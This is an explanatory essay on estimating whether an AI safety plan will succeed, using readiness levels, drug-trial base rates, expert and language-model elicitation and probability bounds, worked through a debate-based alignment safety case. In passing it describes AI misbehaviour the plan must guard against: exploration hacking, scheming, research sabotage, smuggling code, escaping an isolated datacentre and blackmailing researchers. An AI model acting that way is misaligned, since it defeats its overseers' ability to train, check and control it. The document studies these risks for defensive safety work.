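# Estimating whether an AI safety plan will succeed from the maturity of its parts and the redundancy between them

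## What is a safety plan made of, and what would it mean for it to succeed?

An AI safety plan describes how to get from present methods to an AI system that does not cause catastrophic harm. Most plans have several parts that must all work, and many include backups in case one fails. People deciding whether to rely on a plan, or which research to fund, want to know how likely it is to succeed. One way to estimate this is to judge how mature the research on each part is and then combine those judgments. Research maturity is how far a method has moved from an idea to proven use under the conditions in which the plan would use it.

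### Links, chains and layers

A hospital that wants to keep its operating theatre lit through a storm has a plan in this sense. The cable from the switchboard to the theatre is a *link*, a condition that must hold for the plan to succeed. The cable, switchboard and lamps form a *chain*, a set of links that must all hold, so one failure defeats the plan. Power, however, can come from the mains, a diesel generator or a bank of batteries. These are *layers*, protections against the same failure where any one working is enough. *Redundancy* means having more than one layer for the same job.

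A plan can be structured as a chain, in which every link must hold, or as a set of layers, in which any one is enough. A chain is never more reliable than its weakest link, while a set of layers is at least as reliable as its best layer. Real plans nest one structure inside the other. For the theatre, the generator is a single layer, but it is itself a chain, since it needs fuel, a working starter motor and a switch that moves the load across. If the storm could last a week, the tank holds fuel for two days and nobody has arranged a delivery, the chain has a *gap*, a link with no adequate method or evidence behind it. If the batteries stand in the same basement as the generator, one flood can take out both layers, which makes the flood a common cause.

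A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety plan sets out how to make the system safe, and the safety case argues that the plan has worked. The hospital's safety case would be the file its engineer hands to an inspector, containing a claim about how long the operating theatre will keep power, the generator's test records, and the reasoning that connects them. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the same three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links them.

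### Where the approach comes from

Reliability engineers calculate how dependable a machine is from the dependability of its components and how they are arranged. The two basic arrangements are called "series" and "parallel", after the ways of wiring a circuit. An aircraft that can keep flying after losing one of its four engines has its engines in parallel.

Accident researchers arrived at the same structures by asking how things go wrong. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s, a row of five dominoes that runs from a person's upbringing to the injury. In this model, removing any one domino stops the fall, so a defender can treat the chain of causes as a set of layers, each offering a chance to prevent the accident.

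The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the picture that safety professionals now use most. It treats each barrier between a hazard and a victim as a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm gets through when the holes in all the slices line up. *Good and bad reasons The Swiss Cheese Model* (Larouzee, 2020) traces the model through several versions over about ten years. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* divides the holes into active failures, which are slips by front-line workers, and latent failures, such as a flawed design or a bad management decision. A latent failure can open holes in several slices at once.

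*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and the model directs attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. This assumption of randomness suits hospitals better than AI, because an AI system able to look for the holes would not have to wait for them to line up by chance.

Safety cases come from industries such as defence. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* takes its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, whose Defence Standard 00-56 ties safety to "a given application in a given environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) then called for researchers to sketch safety cases for advanced AI to find out where research was missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers treat the safety case as a justification to write once a system exists, whereas safety-critical industries use it to manage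 hazards throughout the system's life. The objection applies more to a finished case assembled just before a release than to a sketch that researchers write years ahead.

### The debate sketch

According to its *Safety Cases* page, UK AISI made its first attempt at a safety case in December 2024, with a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. In January 2025 it published a sketch for keeping a possibly hostile model under control. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) takes on the harder task of arguing that a system capable of serious harm will not try to cause it.

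In debate, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a human judges who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent, so the systems learn to be honest.

Buhl and colleagues picture an agent at work inside an AI company, on AI research. One copy, the oracle, talks with the developers but cannot run code. The other copy sits in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for a fixed time (they suggest twelve hours, in place of one or two weeks of human labour), take out something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. To call this arrangement safe, a developer would have to defend four claims:

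1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays about as honest throughout deployment.
4. The setting tolerates the errors that remain.

The first claim is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do noticeably better by playing differently. Scores that have levelled off are weak evidence of this, because a model may avoid trying certain strategies that would score well, so that training never reinforces them. This problem is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model is not doing this. They list half a dozen ideas for getting such guarantees, but say that nobody yet knows how to get robust ones, and call this a major gap.

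For the second claim, "honest" means giving correct answers, which nobody can check directly, since a judge who could would not need debate. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, far too long to carry out, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every line of dispute. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. The first requirement fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a realistic amount of time. The second fails if human judges are wrong in systematic ways, because training should average out random mistakes but not a shared bias.

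The third claim depends on continued training. While the agent is in use, developers keep putting its answers and actions through debate and retraining it on the results. This corrects errors only after they happen, so it is good enough only where a few errors do little damage.

To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as an error could, then argue that real damage would take more bad actions than the agent can complete in one run. This worst-case assumption addresses the worry that the errors may not be random. The May 2025 research agenda from UK AISI's alignment team points out that standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, while in the worst case for safety the model chooses where they occur.

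The four claims form a chain, so the plan fails if any one of them is false. For example, if the agent is honest in training but drifts afterwards, the plan fails even though the first two claims were true. The fourth claim depends on another chain, because the agent could do harm by faking research, by smuggling malicious code out with its results, or by escaping from the datacentre, and the developer has to block all three routes. The defence against faked research has layers. A separately trained "checker" version of the model puts each finished paper through a number of debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes them all. Each debate is a layer because a false paper has to get past every one, but the same checker takes part in all of them and may have the same blind spots each time.

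Buhl and colleagues also hope for redundancy between whole arguments. A developer could add evidence from behavioural tests or from the model's internals, and several independent arguments might make a decent case even if each had flaws. How much this helps depends largely on whether the arguments really are independent.

### Holes left on purpose

Buhl and colleagues drew their argument as a diagram in which every claim must end in a box of evidence, and they left some boxes blank. One blank box is for the claim that exploration hacking is the main thing that could make training converge on the wrong result, which they describe as mostly a hunch. Another is for stability, the assumption that small changes in the probabilities fed into a debate do not change its outcome. The diagram also includes "defeaters", statements that would undo a piece of evidence if true.

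UK AISI's agenda describes two tasks: break alignment proposals down into safety case sketches with holes, then get researchers from many fields to fill them. The agenda's reason for working this way is that researchers who cannot see how the parts of a plan depend on each other drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to test, and neglect others that the whole plan needs. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes going from a headline safety claim to its sub-claims and then to concrete research problems, and expects most of those problems to remain relevant if another oversight method replaces debate. Much of the detail in a sketch is guesswork about future systems, but *Safety cases at AISI* argues that a detailed sketch is easier to inspect for holes than a general argument and gives a better basis for estimates of success.

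Work on obfuscated arguments shows how a gap in a safety plan can be filled. In May 2025 Buhl and colleagues could only point to a forthcoming protocol, which appeared the next month in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In this protocol, one debater breaks the question into sub-claims, the other only assigns probabilities to them, and the first uses those probabilities to choose which sub-claim to debate further. Its guarantees hold only on average over cases, and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier work on debate had used. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a newer protocol with guarantees for the worst case and for the original, stronger equilibrium. The theory behind this one part of the plan has therefore improved twice in about seventeen months, but a proof about ideal players does not show whether real training produces such players.

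*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed beforehand, to separate the effect of the debate from answers they already knew. Its finding that debate helps people correct their judgments supports the second claim. But in the sketch, a model that imitates human judges decides the debates, so the finding that weaker AI judges don't correct theirs is a reason to test whether that model behaves like the people it imitates.

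The agenda has since attracted funding. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from a £27 million fund, chosen from more than 800 applications. One of the three projects it describes bears fairly directly on the first claim, as it is a new optimiser meant to make it easier to predict where training will settle. By August 2026, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely that year.

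### What "success" has to specify

Estimating the probability that a plan will succeed requires first defining success. The debate sketch shows how much is needed to define it.

A safety plan has to name the harm it is meant to prevent. An alignment safety case covers only egregious harm that the AI causes on its own initiative, so it would not cover a criminal's misuse of the same agent. Buhl and colleagues worked out the case for only one of the three routes to harm, research sabotage.

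It has to name the system, including where it runs. The four claims above are about the copy in the datacentre. The oracle needs its own argument, because it could persuade or blackmail researchers, and a further argument has to show that the two copies together add no new danger. If the company released the same model to the public, the reasoning behind the fourth claim would no longer apply, because that reasoning depends on the sealed datacentre.

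Whether a plan succeeds also depends on the period it has to cover. Buhl and colleagues count bad actions within a single run. Bad actions could add up over a year of runs if the agent interfered with the resets, or if successive copies coordinated without exchanging messages because they are the same model. Continued training might also make the agent more capable, so that it might need fewer bad actions to do damage.

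Finally, the sketch assumes a slightly superhuman system, and Buhl and colleagues use that assumption to set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. They say the fourth claim probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, in which case the third would fail too. They hope for an agent safe enough to do the alignment research that later systems will need.

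*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes that longer plan, in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Each generation is then a link, and something like the debate sketch might support one or more of them. The plan can fail in two ways. Researchers may know that they have found no way to align the next agent, or they may wrongly believe that they have found one. In the first case they can still hold the agent back, so anyone estimating the plan's chances has to decide whether a well-founded refusal to deploy counts as success. The same question comes up within a single debate. The prover-estimator protocol gives no answer to questions where stability fails, which is safe, but a system that mostly gave no answer would be of little use.

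Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could use the techniques of 2025 to turn their sketch into a strong alignment argument. But a link in the argument that lacks support today may still hold by the time the plan needs it. They worded each claim as true or false to keep the diagram readable, and add that a real safety case would do better to state its claims as probabilities.

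## How can research maturity be turned into a probability for each link?

Estimating a plan's chance of success requires a *per-link confidence* for each link, which is the probability, given present evidence, that the link will hold when the plan depends on it. Research maturity is the natural place to start, since engineers have graded it for about fifty years. Converting their grades into probabilities requires either a record of how similar work turned out or someone's judgement.

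### Readiness levels

The usual grades of research maturity are *technology readiness levels*, or TRLs. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the first scale in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency adopted the present nine in the 1990s. At level 1, someone takes a result from basic science and proposes a use for it. Laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, according to *Technology Readiness Levels*, a summary from GAO, the US government's audit office. At level 9, the technology works in actual service as part of a larger system. NASA's example is the fuel cell that made electricity on the space shuttle, though an idea for a major improvement to it would have started at level 1.

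Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, adapted the scale to machine learning, where a system's behaviour comes from data as well as code. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, developed a more detailed version with ten levels, numbered from 0. It starts with mathematics on a whiteboard and moves through small experiments on sample data to tests in simulated settings. From level 4, a team has to use real data from the intended application. At the end of each level, reviewers decide whether the work moves up, and they can return parts of it to an earlier level.

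In both papers, a system's readiness level is that of its least ready part, so a product with nine components at level 8 and one at level 3 is at level 3.

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (August 2026), in *RAIL*, merged the machine-learning levels with two other frameworks into a unified AI readiness scale. The level depends mainly on whether the evidence comes from work on paper, a benchmark, a laboratory or real operation. The unified levels match the general TRLs one for one and correspond to the machine-learning levels as follows.

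| Unified level (same as TRL) | Evidence that puts work at this level | Machine-learning level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles on paper, no experiment yet | 0 |
| 2 | A concept, with exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data | 1 |
| 3 | Proof of principle on benchmarks or in a testbed, with defined metrics | 2 |
| 4 | Components working together in a controlled environment | 3 |
| 5 | Validation on real data that represents the intended use | 4 |
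| 6 | Demonstration inside a larger workflow, and handover from research to product | 5 |
| 7 | A prototype running in the real operating environment | 6–7 |
| 8 | A complete system that has passed its verification and any certification | 8 |
| 9 | Sustained operation, with monitoring and maintenance | 9 |

Vasquez and colleagues lower the level when a foundation is missing. For example, if a team's own description shows that its legal right to the data is unresolved, the work stays at level 4 or below, however good the experiments are. Some of their other rules suit alignment research well. A team gets credit only for what it has demonstrated, not for plans or intentions. A project that builds on a mature component does not inherit the component's maturity. A broad claim gets only the level its own evidence supports, even if a narrower version has reached a higher level. So a method for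 checking AI answers might be at level 3 for questions about short stories but at level 1 for the work of an AI researcher.

### Why a level is not a probability

Maturity levels are ranks, so dividing each level by nine and multiplying the results does not give a valid probability that the plan will succeed. Level 6 comes after level 5, but the scale does not fix the distance between them, and a technology at level 8 is not necessarily twice as likely to work as one at level 4.

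Dividing a maturity level by nine would give an arbitrary probability, as the table shows. Research that has reached validation on real data is at level 5 on the unified scale and level 4 on the machine-learning scale, which gives 0.56 or 0.44. For a plan with two such links, the product is 0.31 or 0.20, although the research is identical.

Lavin and Renard keep maturity and probability separate. They give each project a summary card. Their sample card, for a program that angles solar panels, lists the project at level 7 and, in a different field, reports that the method was stable in 98.8% of simulated scenarios. They also have teams estimate a probability of failure for each requirement, which would be unnecessary if the level already supplied it. Teams multiply that probability by the requirement's importance, on a scale of 1 to 10, to get a risk score.

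A level also records only the tests that a technology has already passed, whereas a safety plan depends on how a method will do on a later and more capable system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) notes that a military AI model can reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Vasquez and colleagues cite case studies in which commercial systems at TRL 9 scored as low as level 1 on a scale that also covered alignment, governance and data. Alignment methods face a harder version of the problem, because a more capable model may get around a method in ways that weaker models never tried.

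The levels also depend on how they are assigned. Vasquez and colleagues had a language model grade ten graduate theses. The average was 4.7 on the original TRL scale and 6.2 on a version that other researchers had adapted to AI. With the unified scale and a panel of specialised AI graders, it was 4.5. Two theses were graded level 4 on the original scale and level 7 on the adapted one. Another reached level 7 on the adapted scale because its author had reconstructed one physical object with a real camera. Vasquez and colleagues think 6.2 is too high, since student projects are rarely one step from deployment. That is reasonable, but they had no human expert ratings to check against.

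Readiness levels are useful for finding the least developed part of a plan and for catching claims that the evidence doesn't yet support. To turn a level into a probability, a forecaster would also need to know how often work at that level went on to succeed.

### Base rates from drug development

Drug developers have this kind of record. A new drug goes through three phases of human trials before the company applies for approval. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients.

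Between 2003 and 2011, about 64% of the drugs in phase 1 moved on to phase 2. About 32% of those in phase 2 reached phase 3, 60% of those in phase 3 reached an application, and regulators approved 83% of the applications. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 10% chance that a drug entering phase 1 would reach the market. The rates can be multiplied because each rate covers only the drugs that passed the previous stage.

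BIO (2021), the trade association of the US biotechnology industry, put the overall chance of getting from phase 1 to approval at 7.9% for 2011 to 2020, and the average time at 10.5 years. An earlier BIO report had put the chance at 9.6%. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts it at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, based on 10,954 development programmes. Even with a sample that large, the base rate fell by about 30% from the earliest estimate to the latest.

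The chance also depends on which drugs one counts. In the earlier BIO report, it was 11.9% without cancer drugs, and drugs for rare diseases did better than average in every phase. Anyone using a base rate has to choose a reference class first, and that choice can matter as much as the data.

The biggest drop comes in phase 2, when developers first find out whether the drug works in patients. Success in phase 1 is only weak evidence that it will. An alignment technique that trains without trouble and leaves a present-day model polite and useful has passed something like phase 1, but we still don't know whether it will do what the plan needs.

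Alignment research has no comparable record. Its methods do not pass through agreed stages, so nobody can count how often they advance from one stage to the next, and no regulator rules on whether a method worked. The decisive trials, on systems capable of serious harm, are mostly still to come. Failures are also harder to detect. A placebo-controlled trial will usually expose a drug that does nothing, but a model that has learned to look honest would pass many tests of honesty.

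Using the 8% success rate for drugs would not solve this, since it comes from trials on humans, a species that stays the same from one trial to the next. The drug record is more useful as a check on optimism. Each of those drugs looked promising enough in the laboratory for a company to pay for human trials, and more than nine in ten still failed.

### Asking experts

Without a record, forecasters turn to expert elicitation, which means asking people who know the field for a probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how this would work for a safety case about cyberattacks. The experts would estimate P(C|E), the probability that a claim C is true given the evidence E. If the claim is that a model scored below some threshold, and the test report shows that it did, the probability is 1. Claims about the future are harder. One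 of the paper's examples is the claim that a company will take its AI system offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. Estimating that probability means guessing whether executives would follow their own emergency protocol when doing so was expensive.

Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. It includes writing down the probability of a claim before seeing the evidence, P(C), as well as after, P(C|E), which is particularly useful for judging research. Ways to compare the two include the difference P(C|E) − P(C) and the logarithm of the ratio P(C|E)/P(C). Suppose an expert gives a claim 0.90 after seeing the research and would have given it 0.88 without it. The expert's confidence is high, but almost none of it comes from the research, and more research of the same kind probably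 won't add much either.

By the same reasoning, a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but expected if the claim were true. Ten repeats of one experiment therefore support a claim less than a single result from a different kind of test.

The estimate also depends on who makes it. The people who build a safety case want it to succeed, and Barrett and colleagues expect this to bias their search for evidence. They suggest a courtroom-like process in which the builders argue for the case and challengers, first from inside the company and then from outside, look for reasons to reject it. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch.

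Challengers can find doubts that the builders missed, but that doesn't make anyone good at quantifying them. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If 19 out of 20 days that the forecaster predicts will be sunny turn out to be sunny, people have grounds for 95% confidence in the next such forecast. Experts predicting whether alignment methods will work on future systems have no such track record.

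### A Delphi panel of language models

The Delphi method is a structured form of elicitation. Experts give estimates separately, see a summary of what the others said, and revise. Barrett and colleagues wanted a version that outsiders could rerun, so they replaced the experts with language models. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They set up 50 "experts", all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist.
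2. Each expert read a description of the question and gave a probability between 0% and 100%. Barrett and colleagues set the model's randomness high so that the answers would vary.
3. If the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, the panel stopped. Otherwise the experts saw a summary of the round and answered again, for at most five rounds.
4. The final estimate was a weighted average, with more weight for experts whose answers changed less between rounds.

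Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, all of which had appeared on the forecasting website Metaculus after 1 December 2023. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it should not have included the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. It was better calibrated even though the forecasters' estimates came from the end of each question's forecasting period and could draw on several months of extra news. Disagreement within the panel also tended to be higher on questions it got wrong. That would be a useful warning sign, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

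They then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber safety case. The panel's estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten repeat runs, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, although Barrett and colleagues count it in the method's favour. All fifty experts are the same model with different instructions, so their agreement mostly shows that the model is consistent with itself. The weighting makes this worse because an expert that repeats its first answer despite the feedback gets more weight than one whose answer improves in response.

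Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being informative. If 40% of a set of questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The panel tended to give more moderate answers than Metaculus, and its estimates for seven quite different defeaters fell within 11 points of each other, not much more than the variation between runs.

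Barrett and colleagues note that the panel differed most from Metaculus on political and organisational questions, where it lacked recent information, and they suggest mixing human experts with models. A newer model would probably forecast better. But their test works because Metaculus questions get answers, and nobody yet knows whether a training method will keep a future system honest. For that kind of claim, the panel's estimate is easy to produce and others can reproduce it, but there is no evidence that it is right.

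### Effort and maturity

Counting papers and researchers is much easier than doing any of this, but it measures effort. In 2025, work on sparse coding, which tries to break a neural network's internal activity into readable pieces, produced several times as many papers as work on debate. That doesn't show which method is closer to working under the conditions a plan would impose, because a field can publish a lot when its experiments are cheap or when its main problem remains unsolved. For a theoretical link, a single proof may also matter more than fifty papers.

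Maturity can fall even as effort accumulates. In NASA's example, an engineer changes the technology and starts again from level 1. An AI safety method can lose maturity without changing at all, because the model it is applied to changes. In September 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A maturity grade for a monitoring method therefore needs to include a date and the name of the model.

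### Grading the four debate claims

The debate sketch depends on four claims: training makes the agent good at the debate game, a good player is mostly honest, the honesty lasts through deployment, and the setting tolerates the remaining errors. The published evidence for these claims is very uneven.

The evidence that training produces good players is weak. Buhl and colleagues divide the claim into three parts: efficient players exist, training settles down, and it settles in the right place. A proof could establish the first, and developers can check the second from the scores. The third is harder to support. Their evidence that training can find the right place in a reasonable time comes from a theorem about games simple enough to write out as a table, and debate is too complex for that. They also worry that a model may know things by intuition that would take an enormous tree of explicit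 arguments to defend.

Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies so that training will not reinforce them, is a further obstacle. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues described ideas for detecting it. One is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back better strategies. As described then, these ideas would be at level 1 or 2 of the unified scale. UK AISI's 2026 grant for a more predictable optimiser funds further work on this problem, which may later produce evidence.

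There is more evidence for the claim that good players are honest, but it is mixed. The theory has improved twice since May 2025, but the experiments are less encouraging. In the studies that Buhl and colleagues review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judges could not. That gain had not carried over to settings where debaters and judges had roughly the same information. In the plan, the debaters' advantage would come from greater ability, so tests that hide a text from the judge are an imperfect substitute. Most of the experiments also used the same reading-comprehension dataset and short, simple debates, which puts them at about level 3.

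The 2026 comparison of human and AI judges is encouraging about human judges, but less so about the simulated judges in the sketch. The prover-estimator protocol also has a known flaw that lets a debater change a word's definition from one sub-claim to the next without penalty.

The claim that honesty lasts has a good argument behind it, but the sketch gives little direct evidence for it. The argument goes back to Paul Christiano's 2021 work on low-stakes settings. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, k the delay before retraining, and T the number of time steps. With a perfect training objective, a continually retrained system loses at most on the order of ρk√T in total compared with an aligned one. The average loss per step is therefore at most on the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows.

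However, debate is an imperfect objective. If it leaves an error rate of ε′, Buhl and colleagues add a term of ρε′T to the bound. This term grows in proportion to T, so its average over T never shrinks, and continued training cannot make up for a debate game that rewards some wrong answers. Continued training is ordinary practice in machine learning, but under the rule that maturity does not carry over, developers would still have to show that it works in this plan. For example, they would need to retrain often enough and keep many copies of the model up to date.

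The claim that the setting tolerates errors can be checked with a simple calculation, but the inputs are hard to find. Developers multiply the number of actions in a run by the error rate, then compare the result with Z, the number of bad actions that successful sabotage would take. For example, 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate would give ten bad actions on average, so Z would have to be well above ten. Buhl and colleagues have no measured value for Z and expect to argue for one by working through possible attacks. They also list the definition of an "action" inside the datacentre as an open question.

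The physical side of this claim is better supported, since isolating a datacentre from the outside world is a familiar security problem, but doing it well still takes work. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a significant number of its workloads remained paused until it had moved them into research environments that met a stricter security standard.

If a system is only as ready as its least ready part, the whole sketch was no further along in May 2025 than its ideas for preventing exploration hacking. This identifies the weakest link but doesn't give the probability that it will hold, or anyone's estimate of that probability.

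### Illustrative confidences

A worked example still needs a probability for each link. The ones below are illustrative, not findings, as Buhl and colleagues put no probabilities on their claims.

| Link | Illustrative confidence |
|---|---|
| Training makes the agent good at the debate game | 0.9 |
| An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest | 0.6 |
| The agent stays about as honest throughout deployment | 0.7 |
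| The setting tolerates the errors that remain | 0.8 |

An illustrative 0.6 means that about six out of ten claims with equally good support would turn out to be true. The numbers differ enough to make the effect of each link easy to follow, and they do not correspond to the grades above. In particular, the 0.9 is much higher than the evidence on exploration hacking would justify.

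## How do the links combine when every one must hold?

The illustrative plan has four links, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Its chance of success could be anything from 0 to 0.6, depending on how the links affect each other.

### The chain rule

Take two links, A and B. P(B|A), the probability that B holds given that A does, is by definition P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

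P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Treating "A and B" as a single event brings in a third link in the same way, and then a fourth. For the debate sketch, with links L1 to L4, the result is

P(all four) = P(L1) × P(L2|L1) × P(L3|L1, L2) × P(L4|L1, L2, L3)

This is the *chain rule*, and it is exact no matter how the links affect each other. The links can go in any order, so a forecaster can choose the order that makes the conditional probabilities easiest to judge.

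The third factor is the chance that the agent stays honest, given that training has worked and good debaters have turned out to be honest. Debate research would have gone well in that case, so this chance may be higher than anyone's present confidence in L3 by itself.

The illustrative confidences are for each link taken by itself. If the links are *independent*, meaning that learning that some of them held would not change the chances of the others, the conditions make no difference and the chain rule becomes a plain product:

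0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.302

So the illustrative plan will probably fail, although each of its links will probably hold.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

A forecaster who doesn't know how the links affect each other can still put limits on the probability that they all hold. The upper limit is the confidence in the weakest link, which in the illustrative plan is L2, at 0.6. The plan would reach that limit if the other three links held whenever L2 did.

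The lower limit comes from adding up the doubts, where the doubt in a link is 1 minus its confidence. The chance that at least one link fails is at most the sum of the doubts, since adding them counts a case twice if two links fail in it. For n links with confidences p₁ to pₙ, this gives

P(all hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The illustrative doubts are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to exactly 1, so the lower limit is 0. The plan would be certain to fail if no two links ever failed together, because the four failures would then cover every possible case.

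The limits are much closer together when confidence is high. Four links at 0.99 give a lower limit of 0.96, a product of 0.961 and an upper limit of 0.99. Dependence therefore matters most when links have weak support, as they do in most alignment plans.

### Links that share a condition

In the debate sketch, L2 and L3 both need human judges without a systematic bias, since continued training relies on the same judging.

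Suppose, as an illustration, that the judges are free of such bias with probability 0.5. If they are, L2 holds with probability 0.9 and L3 with probability 0.95. If they are not, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.45. These average out to the same illustrative confidences as before, 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose also that the two links have nothing else in common. The chance that both hold is then

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.495

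Multiplying 0.6 by 0.7 gives only 0.42 because it leaves out the evidence that L2 provides about the judges. If L2 holds, the probability that the judges are unbiased rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises the probability of L3 from 0.7 to 0.825. The probability that both links hold is therefore 0.6 × 0.825, or 0.495. If the other two links are independent, the probability that all four hold in the illustrative plan rises from 0.302 to 0.356.

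Positive dependence makes a chain more likely to hold because its links tend to fail together. One failure is enough to defeat the plan, so a second failure in the same case does no further damage, and more cases have no failures at all. The same overlap is harmful among backup layers, because they protect the plan only when at least one of them holds.

Links can also work against each other. A more capable agent may be better at the debate game, which helps L1, but it may also need fewer bad actions to do damage, which hurts L4. This conflict can have little effect in the illustrative plan. L1 and L4 hold together with probability 0.72 if they are independent and at least 0.7 under any dependence. If the other links are independent, the conflict could at worst lower the probability that every link holds to 0.294.

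### A cyber safety case in numbers

Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues used to weigh evidence, also has rules for combining confidence. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want reviewers to check the logic before any calculation. The sub-claims of each step should together guarantee the claim above them. This often requires a *side-claim*, such as a statement that the listed hazards are the only ones.

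If the sub-claims are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply their confidences. Under their more cautious rule, the *sum of doubts*, the doubt in a claim is at most the total of the doubts in the claims it rests on, which gives the lower limit on confidence described above.

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a small part of their cyber safety case. The claim was that the developer would need at most seven days to notice a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline. Three sub-claims supported it, with confidences that Barrett and colleagues assumed for the example:

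| Sub-claim | Assumed confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | 0.8 |

The product of these three is 0.43. Four side-claims, one for each sub-claim and one for the step that joins them, lowered the result to 0.2. The sum of doubts gave a result below zero, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to 0.

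The side-claims more than halved the answer, so leaving them out overstates a plan's chance of success. The 0.302 for the illustrative plan assumes that the four links are enough to make the agent safe. Adding that assumption as a side-claim with an illustrative probability of 0.9 would lower the result to 0.272.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the seven-day claim. If all seven components had the same confidence, each would need 99.286% under the sum of doubts and 99.270% under the product. The two figures are close because small doubts rarely overlap. By the same calculation, each component in a case with seventy would need about 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues think that even 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for claims like these, and a full safety case is much larger than this fragment.

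They also write, incorrectly, that independent doubts add up exactly and that the lower limit assumes independence. Doubts add up exactly only if no two of them can be true at once. Independent doubts of 0.1 and 0.2 can both be true, so they combine to 0.28 rather than 0.3. The lower limit holds without assuming independence, which is the main reason to use it.

For this fragment, the product is probably too low. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and the same people may support all three sub-claims, which would make them succeed or fail together. The three sub-claims are also sufficient for the conclusion but not all necessary, because speed in one step can make up for delay in another. If monitoring took two days but the update took only four, the system could still be offline within seven, even though the first sub-claim would be false.

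Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, tried to allow for this by giving each sub-claim a weight, so that doubt about a minor hazard lowers confidence less than doubt about a severe one. When every weight is 1, their formula reduces to the product. With lower weights, it oddly caps confidence in the conclusion at the average weight. If two sub-claims are both certain but have weights of 1 and 0.1, confidence in the conclusion is only 0.55.

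Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance case and found, by altering the original examples, that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby defend the product of the links' probabilities as a very simple special case, because it applies only after the logic has passed review.

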